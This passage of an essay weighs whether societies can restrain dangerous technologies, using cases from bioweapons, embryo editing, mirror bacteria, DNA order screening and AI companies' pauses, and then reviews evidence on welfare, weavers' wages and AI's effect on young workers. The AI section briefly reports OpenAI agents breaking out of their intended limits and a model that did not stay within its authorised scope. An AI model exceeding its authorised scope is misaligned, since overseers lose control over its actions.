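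Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. Joy had foreseen the difficulty because he thought verification gets harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one. For example, the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon.

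Nearly 190 countries now belong to the convention, and most of them have apparently never wanted such weapons. The US government says that Russia and North Korea still have programmes. The treaty supports Joy's belief that governments can give up a whole class of weapons, but it would be a poor safeguard against a weapon that would be dangerous even if only one government built it.

### Children with edited genes

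In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, although fertility clinics already had a safe way to protect the children of infected fathers. A third edited child was born in 2019. Chinese guidelines had forbidden pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003, and the organisers of an international meeting had called them irresponsible in 2015.

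He Jiankui got around both by working in secret. A Chinese court found that he and his colleagues had forged an ethical approval, and sentenced him to three years in prison. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and none of them told the public. Bill Joy wanted scientists to report dangerous work by their colleagues, and this case is discouraging because these scientists would have risked little by speaking up.

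In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. They suggested that governments voluntarily commit to it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. No such agreement followed, but a 2020 survey found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies already prohibited such pregnancies, five of them with exceptions, and that no country expressly allowed them. China made them a crime in 2021. In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. American start-ups were raising money that year to study embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, had about $30 million and promised not to start a pregnancy until research had shown that the method was safe.

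The limit has held fairly well, since no other births of gene-edited babies are publicly known. It resembles Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment and Bill McKibben's distinction, because doctors may still edit a patient's own cells. American and British regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle-cell disease, in 2023.

But few people yet have a strong reason to break the rule. Most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Nobody knows how to make a child much more intelligent by editing, because thousands of genetic differences each have a tiny effect on intelligence. If someone learned how, parents would face the competition that McKibben feared, and governments might compete as well.

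He Jiankui's experiment also shows how much depends on the harm a single violation can do. It affected three children, and most governments then tightened or kept their rules. If a violation released a contagious organism, tightening the rules afterward might be too late.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria recognise their targets partly by the shape of their molecules, so many natural defences might miss a mirror bacterium.

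On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to attempts to create a mirror organism. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that they included two Nobel laureates and sixteen members of national academies, and describes the 299-page technical report behind their warning. They warned that an accidental release could spread a deadly infection among people, animals and plants. In a passage from *Science* reprinted by GMWatch, they recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. They also want funders to publicly refuse to fund such work.

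Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they don't believe anyone is actively trying to make a mirror bacterium, and that several American funders have said they will not pay for it. ECOticias names the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, and adds that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which might lead to government regulation of the key technologies. The US National Academies have also published the proceedings of a workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

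So far, the only checks on building a mirror microbe are that funders read proposals and that the few researchers with the necessary skills know one another. These may be enough for now, because a viable mirror microbe would probably take at least a decade to build, and a laboratory would need funding for years of salaries and equipment. The checks would be much less effective against a government that wanted a weapon.

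Joy can cite this case with some justification, because an argument persuaded scientists to give up a goal that had excited them, before it had harmed anyone. Kurzweil can cite it too, because they rejected one kind of organism and kept the useful related chemistry. Mirror proteins may make good drugs because they seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions, according to BBC Science Focus.

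The commercial value of those proteins also makes the limit less secure. Laboratories have already built several of the parts a mirror cell would need, and other biologists are learning to assemble ordinary cells from scratch. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life was growing. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist who makes mirror molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and he and others think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. But if scientists wait to restrict the research until only one step remains, many more people will be able to take that step.

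### Orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories usually order genes from companies that assemble DNA to a customer's design. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short, deliberately altered piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address. In 2009 several of the largest companies agreed to screen customers and to compare orders with a database of dangerous organisms. They lost little business, since hardly any legitimate customer wants the forbidden sequences. But screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it has a small advantage.

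The companies in this group say they have about 80 percent of the market, but they may stop fewer than 80 percent of attackers, because an attacker can choose a seller outside the group. Researchers at MIT tried to get past companies' checks by ordering disguised or divided pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, whose genome Kurzweil and Joy had wanted to keep off the web. Of the 38 companies tested, 36 supplied the pieces. The researchers had bought only fragments, and turning them into a live virus would have taken considerable skill.

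Governments have mostly relied on voluntary guidance to get companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that requirement, and they missed the deadline.

Defenders have done better with the screening software. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that artificial intelligence could redesign toxins so that the programs overlooked many of them. They told the companies privately, and improved programs then caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. This is close to the process Kurzweil admired in the defence against computer viruses. Screening as a whole supports his view less well. It is the kind of narrow limit he favoured, but it is still easy to evade because the sellers compete and no law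 requires all of them to take part.

### Why nobody has built a free-living nanomachine

Nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines that Joy feared, so nobody has broken the Foresight Institute's guideline against them, which Kurzweil endorsed, but this doesn't show that the guideline works.

The guideline forbids only machines that could replicate in the wild, and it probably deserves little of the credit for their absence. It would allow a replicator that works only in a laboratory with special supplies, but nobody has built a general-purpose machine of that kind either. Since the guideline can't explain the absence of machines it permits, the difficulty of building replicators is the better explanation.

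Many specialists doubted that self-replicating nanomachines were possible. A nanotechnology researcher at the 2003 congressional hearing called the fear of them "science fiction, not science fact", according to Semiconductor Digest. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to put single atoms in place. Eric Drexler disputed this, but in 2004 he and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, wrote that factories could make products atom by atom without free-living replicators. Such replicators therefore had no obvious customer, and governments spent their nanotechnology budgets mainly on materials, electronics and medicine.

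Fear may have discouraged a few researchers, but no team is known to have been able to build a replicator and chosen not to. This absence therefore supports none of the three positions. Mirror bacteria differ because ordinary bacteria already prove that a cell of that size can copy itself.

### AI companies under competition

The makers of advanced AI are much closer to the competitors in Kaczynski's theory, so the theory should hold for them if it holds anywhere. They are rich and evenly matched, and governments regard their products as a source of national power.

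Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it replaced this promise in February 2026 with a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its central argument, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together if that became necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist,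 Jakub Pachocki. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

OpenAI then held back several times after its AI agents broke out of their intended limits. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's November statement *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that the company did not know whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

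On 12 September Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict chip exports. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

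The public agreement that followed was weaker. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency to supervise it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories did not agree to slow down, and Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China.

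Anthropic went further on its own in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and protect it from theft. He also says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the pace METR measured, a rival that kept going could lengthen the tasks its models can complete by about 40 percent in six weeks. Anthropic will probably lose less ground than that, because smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety, security and related work, in addition to dozens who have already moved.

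In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software blogger at Tech Trenches doubts that any outsider could confirm the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. But the best evidence that the delay is real comes from the same post, which notes that Anthropic had mentioned it in October in the prospectus for its sale of shares, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the day of the essay. An index was adding the company that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but the delay clearly didn't alarm them.

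The evaluators may eventually provide better evidence. TheZvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not yet given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI proposes limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures.

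These events count against the simplest version of Kaczynski's theory, because companies in a fierce race gave up time and money. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers the explanation that competition can reward restraint. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that cost little. It is less likely to make a company give up its lead, and Amodei doesn't rely on it for that, since he now wants Congress to legally bind every company.

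The pauses give Joy little support, because all were temporary and the companies still intend to build more capable machines. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Kurzweil's preference for narrow limits fits the evidence better, but he trusted the market to keep AI safe step by step, whereas the heads of two leading companies now say they need common rules.

### The conditions for success

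The table compares how hard each limit is to keep. "Cost" means what somebody would have to spend to break it.

| Case | Number of actors | Visibility | Cost | Commercial value | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Dozens of laboratories | Fairly high, because scientists publish | Low | Small at the time | Colleagues, later funders and committees |
| Biological weapons | Nearly 200 states | Low | High for a state-sized programme | Almost none | No routine inspections |
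| Edited children | Many clinics and laboratories | Low until someone announces a birth | Modest | Small now, perhaps large later | National laws and ethics committees |
| Mirror bacteria | A few laboratories | Fairly high | High, over a decade or so | Small, except for mirror molecules | Funders and colleagues |
| Dangerous DNA orders | Dozens of sellers, many thousands of buyers | High to the seller | Low | Small | Mostly the sellers themselves |
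| Free-living nanomachines | None able so far | Unknown | Unknown | No obvious market | None |
| Advanced AI | Perhaps ten companies | Data centres high, training runs low | Billions of dollars | Very large | Company reports and a few evaluators |

The limits that held best required little sacrifice. Biologists in 1974 lost a few months, and the opponents of mirror life gave up something they could not yet make. None of these cases involved rivals giving up, for many years, a technology that they knew how to build, that would have made them rich, and that their armies wanted.

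A limit is also harder to maintain when more parties are able to break it. Suppose each party has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping to the limit in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep to it for ten years is about 95 percent with five parties and about 14 percent with 200. The lower figure is alarming for a contagious germ, where one failure may be enough to cause a disaster, but much less so for gene-edited children. AI has the advantage of few leading companies, but more will be able to build a model of any given ability as computing becomes cheaper.

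Dangerous work can be harder to hide when it requires expensive equipment. An inspector can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city far more easily than a flask of bacteria. But the inspector needs the company's cooperation to learn what the computers are doing, so Joy's problem of telling permitted work from forbidden work remains.

Deciding between Joy, Kurzweil and Kaczynski would require a case in which rivals could all build a dangerous technology, profit from it immediately and check on one another. Joy would be right if the rivals gave up the technology completely for decades. Kurzweil would be right if such bans kept collapsing or driving the work underground, while narrower limits held and defences stopped the occasional violation. Kaczynski's theory would gain the most support if rivals abandoned even a well-inspected limit because whoever left first pulled ahead.

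Amodei's proposals could provide a small version of this test. According to Tech Trenches, he wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait. If Congress passed such a law, inspectors could record whether companies still waited when a Chinese competitor was a few weeks behind. One year of compliance would show little, because rivals may not come that close. Ten years of compliance, during which the lead changed several times, would be hard to reconcile with Kaczynski's theory, though he set no date by which restraint has to fail.

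## Whether technological progress has made life better

Kurzweil expects technology to improve life partly because he thinks it has done so for centuries. According to Honigmann, Kurzweil argues in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that literacy is up, deaths around birth are down, solar power is spreading and democracy is becoming more firmly established. In a talk reported by AI for Good, a United Nations platform, he also cited the decline of extreme poverty, longer lives and the spread of electricity. He thinks people overlook these gains because they happen too gradually to make the front page. He also predicts that most aspects of life will get "exponentially better" in the coming decades.

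The table compares his main measures over time. The recent figures come from UN agencies, except those for people living on less than $3 a day, which come from the World Bank. The early literacy figure comes from Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and the life expectancy for 1900 is a rough estimate by historians.

| Measure | Earlier | Recent | Where progress has slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths before the age of five | Nearly 13 million in 1990 | 4.9 million in 2024 | Decline over 60 percent slower since 2015 |
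| Life expectancy worldwide | About 32 years in 1900 | About 73 years in 2024 | Fell by more than a year and a half in the pandemic, then recovered |
| People in extreme poverty | About 2.3 billion in 1990 | A little over 800 million in 2025 | Numbers still rising in sub-Saharan Africa |
| Adults who can read | 12 percent in the early 1800s | About 88 percent | About 740 million adults still can't |

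Kurzweil is right about the direction of all four, but "exponentially" is harder to defend. UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) reports that the death rate for children under five has fallen by about 60 percent since 1990, equivalent to halving about every 26 years. But WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) says the pace of decline has dropped by more than 60 percent since 2015. At the slower pace, the next halving would take more than two and a half times as long. UN IGME projects 27.3 million deaths from 2025 to 2030, or about 4.6 million a year, only about 7 percent fewer than in 2024. Computers have improved enormously since 2015, so child survival doesn't follow the curve for computing.

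The record on violence is mixed. In western Europe, the murder rate fell from perhaps 20 or more per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about 1 today. But the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving a state in 2024, more than in any earlier year since 1946. Democracy has also declined. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates political systems, reported in 2025 that autocracies outnumbered democracies for the first time in twenty years.

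### Technology or institutions

The question of what percentage of these gains technology caused often has no answer, because technology produced them only in combination with other things. Suppose a vaccine prevents 90 percent of deaths from a disease among the children who receive it, and clinics reach 80 percent of children. Together they prevent 72 percent of the deaths. If either were missing, no deaths would be prevented, so the entire reduction could be attributed to the vaccine or equally to the clinics.

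It is more useful to ask which of the two would save more lives if it improved. In this example, raising the vaccine's effectiveness to 95 percent would prevent 76 percent of deaths, while reaching 95 percent of children would prevent about 86 percent. Child mortality now follows much the same pattern. WHO says that most of the remaining deaths are preventable with proven, cheap methods and good health care, which means many of these children lack a clinic, a trained midwife or a government that pays for both.

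Technology probably mattered more in the middle of the twentieth century. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 percent of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He attributed much of the rest to the spread of medical and public health methods, such as vaccination and spraying against malaria. Poor countries could copy these methods without first becoming rich. This supports Kurzweil's view, although governments still had to organise the spraying.

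Institutions deserve more of the credit for the other gains. Printed books existed for centuries before most people could read them, and mass literacy came with mass schooling. China had the largest fall in extreme poverty after its government let farmers sell crops for profit and opened the country to trade. Its factories at first used mostly foreign methods. The United States has some of the world's most advanced medicine, yet Americans live about five years less than Spaniards. New technology lets a society do more for its members, but two societies with the same technology can treat their members very differently.

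### Costs the averages leave out

Critics can accept all these figures and point to damage that none of them measures. The year 2024 was the first in which the world was more than 1.5°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. Conservationists have recorded the extinction of about 900 species since 1500, surely an undercount because most species are still undescribed. An intergovernmental panel estimated in 2019 that about a million species face extinction, many within decades, though people could still prevent some of these losses.

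Air pollution contributes to about eight million deaths a year. Much of it comes from engines and power stations, but nearly three million of the deaths are due to smoke from household cooking fires. Those families need more technology, such as gas or electric stoves, so air pollution is only partly evidence against technological progress.

The harm from weapons is the hardest to weigh against longer lives. The atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. But about 12,000 warheads still exist. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people by darkening the sky with soot. Nobody knows how likely such a war is, but if the chance were, for illustration, one in a thousand each year, the expected toll would be five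 million deaths a year, about the number of young children who die annually. Life expectancy figures would not reflect this danger until a war began.

Researchers disagree about how much digital media harms adolescents' mental health. The share of American high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 percent in 2011 to 57 percent in 2021, then fell to 53 percent in 2023. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, found in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being.

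Experiments suggest that social media has a small effect on well-being. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, the group's well-being rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The experiment is better evidence of causation than a survey, but it covered only adults and one website. It also can't show what would happen if a whole school gave up its phones, because a student who quits alone may miss what her friends are arranging online.

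### Cotton workers and their wages

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson try to explain why new technology helps workers in some periods and harms them in others. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they dispute what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that better machines eventually raise everyone's wages. They restate the argument in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), using wage data from the British cotton industry.

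They distinguish average from marginal productivity. Suppose 100 weavers make 1,000 yards of cloth a day, then the owner installs ten machines that let ten people make 2,000. Average output per worker rises from 10 yards to 200, but an eleventh worker would add almost nothing, because there is no machine for him to run. Employers hire based on what one more worker would add, so demand for workers can fall while average output rises. Wages rise if the machines create new tasks for people, or if other industries expand enough to hire them.

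Mechanization of the cotton industry first helped handloom weavers and then hurt them. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, but by about 1795 machines had cut this to 300 hours. Cheap yarn created well-paid work for people who wove it at home on handlooms. Then weaving moved into factories too. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, a handloom weaver earned 240 pence a week in 1806 but only 99 pence in 1820, while a factory worker's weekly pay rose only from 121 pence to 124.

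The power loom can't explain the whole fall. In 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 power looms, little more than one for every hundred handloom weavers, yet average pay in the industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815. Weaving was easy to learn and the good wages had attracted thousands of newcomers, so overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall. The overcrowding still began with machinery, because mechanised spinning had created the boom in weaving.

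Acemoglu and Johnson also stress workers' lack of power. Workers could not legally bargain together, and fewer than 10 percent of men could vote. Factory owners informally agreed not to hire workers who had quit another mill nearby. Acemoglu and Johnson think gains spread widely only after about 1850, when railways and heavy industry created new tasks and workers gained unions and votes. By then, many of the weavers who had lost their living were dead. British wage figures also leave out the people who grew the cotton. The American crop rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, and enslaved people picked most of it.

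Economic historians accept that the weavers suffered but dispute how far their case represents the whole economy. In *Slow real wage growth during the industrial revolution*, Crafts finds that labour's share of national income changed little. ITIF (2020), an American think tank that favours new technology, draws on his figures to show that output per worker rose by 16 percent from 1770 to 1820 and wages by 12 percent, or about 0.3 and 0.2 percent a year. On these figures, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did, and owners had no large gains to keep from their workers. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) adds that even slow wage growth may have been a good result while the population was growing so fast.

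Acemoglu and Johnson report that estimates of the rise in real wages between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 percent, depending on the data. Most series rely on daily pay and a guess at how many days people worked. In *Unreal wages?*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf instead use the pay of workers on yearly contracts, and conclude that the older series underestimate incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

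A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the historian Emma Griffin, who argues that ordinary people benefited early because industry offered them regular jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson also cite Griffin, for her compatible finding that men's higher wages didn't always reach their wives and children.

The dates don't fit the argument about power very well. Most historians agree that real wages were growing steadily from the mid to late 1830s, but Parliament gave the vote to many urban working men only in 1867 and gave unions secure legal status only in 1871. New tasks therefore better explain the first broad rise in wages, and bargaining power better explains later gains, including shorter hours. City Journal also questions the book's account of unions. Caprettini (2023), in *D. Acemoglu and S. Johnson, Power and Progress*, finds it plausible that societies choose among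 several paths for technology but wishes the book had described more of the rejected ones.

The example of the weavers disproves the claim that machines always help the workers they affect within a reasonable time, but it does not show that owners usually keep the gains.

### Are people becoming superfluous?

Kaczynski predicted that organisations would stop needing people once machines made better decisions. The best current evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month through June 2026. They followed the same firms throughout and sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work AI could affect.

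They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

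Firms produced this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, and layoffs did not increase. The declines were largest where people use AI to do tasks for them, with no similar pattern where they use it to help with their own work. This is some evidence that AI is responsible, because a general slump in office jobs should not depend on how people use AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI did about 18 percentage points worse than those in the least exposed, but they don't claim to have proved that AI was the cause. The difference shrinks to 9 points when they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points, which could be due to chance, when they also adjust for remote work and interest rates. The adjustment for education is hard to interpret, since AI may affect graduates' jobs because it is good at what universities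 teach. The two groups of occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work rather than AI for the fall in the share of new hires who are junior. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The jobs that AI can affect are mostly the ones people can do from home. The two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When Lambert and Schindler consider each kind of exposure separately, a difference of two standard deviations between occupations predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share. When they consider both together, the effect of remote work remains and the effect of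 AI mostly disappears.

Their explanation is that juniors need supervision and learn by working near experienced colleagues. Remote work makes them more expensive to supervise and slower to teach, so firms have less reason to hire them. The timing supports this explanation. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a commentary on the paper, points out that the decline in junior hiring began early in 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

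Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about remote work. In Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask reports lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work and no consistent harm from exposure to AI. Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z’s Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026) says New York Fed research linked such jobs to as much as 64 percent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. However, SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that several other studies found that hiring of young workers declined in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

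Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation using Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, and the gap fell only from 18 points to 15. The two teams may disagree because one counts young people in work in a single country up to mid-2026, while the other measures the junior share of new hires in four countries up to 2025. Remote work explains the start of the decline better than it explains why the gap kept widening into 2026, long after most firms had settled their office rules. Both causes may contribute, but the occupations they affect overlap, so it is hard to say how much each matters.

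Even if AI caused the entire gap, this would fall far short of Kaczynski's claim. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and just over half of them were in the exposed jobs, so the missing jobs are about 1 percent of all jobs in the sample. Older workers are still finding work in the same occupations, so firms still need people to do these jobs. If Lambert and Schindler are right, better management could bring back many of the junior jobs.

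Good employment figures can't refute a forecast about far better machines, and they can be misleading even about the present. In the British cotton industry, the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, while their pay fell by more than half. Employment alone would have suggested that Britain needed them more than ever. Pay is therefore the better warning sign, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues have so far found no comparable gap in base pay. A long fall in both pay and employment, across all ages and most occupations, would be much stronger evidence for Kaczynski.

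### Welfare and self-direction

Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the figures. Kurzweil mostly counts measurable things, such as years of life and income. Kaczynski cares about whether people reach goals by their own effort, and McKibben about whether their achievements still mean anything to them. Winner asks whether people have any say in how they live.

The same change can be a gain by one measure and a loss by another. In 1820, a weaver who left home work for a factory job could raise his weekly earnings from 99 pence to 124, a gain of 25 percent, but he lost control over his working day. At home he chose when to start and when to rest, and he could talk or sing with his family as they worked around the loom. In the factory, an overseer and a machine set his hours and pace.

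Many weavers stayed at home. A man who could have worked in a factory but refused gave up 25 pence a week, so his independence was worth at least a quarter of his earnings to him. Still, weavers' choices are not a very good way to put both scales into money. Many men never had the choice, because factories preferred to hire women and children and had only about 11,000 weaving jobs in 1820. A weaver with hungry children might also have gone to the factory even if he valued his freedom just as much as those who stayed at home.

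The answer depends on the starting point too. The weaver in the factory had lost both independence and income since 1806, when he earned 240 pence a week. His grandchildren might have earned far more than he ever did and never missed a freedom they had not known. Kurzweil could take their contentment as a sign of progress, while Kaczynski could take it as a sign that the system had trained them to want what it offered. No survey can decide between these readings, because the grandchildren would say they were satisfied in either case.

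The two scales partly overlap. A child who dies at three never gets to direct her own life, and a woman who can read and choose when to have children has more control over hers than most of her ancestors did. Few people in 1800 had a weaver's independence, since many were serfs, slaves or servants. So technology and the institutions around it have given a great many people more control over their lives, even if they have left some with less. A critic who values freedom above comfort has to count both the people who gained control and those who lost it.

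A person can think, as Joy did, that technology has improved life and still fear what comes next. A long record of falling child mortality doesn't refute this fear, because an engineered plague would not appear in the record until it happened. Critics also can't use a forecast of extinction to show that people are already worse off. They need to point to harms that have already happened, like the weavers' lost wages and independence, and weigh them against the tens of millions of children who would have died if death rates had stayed at their 1990 level.
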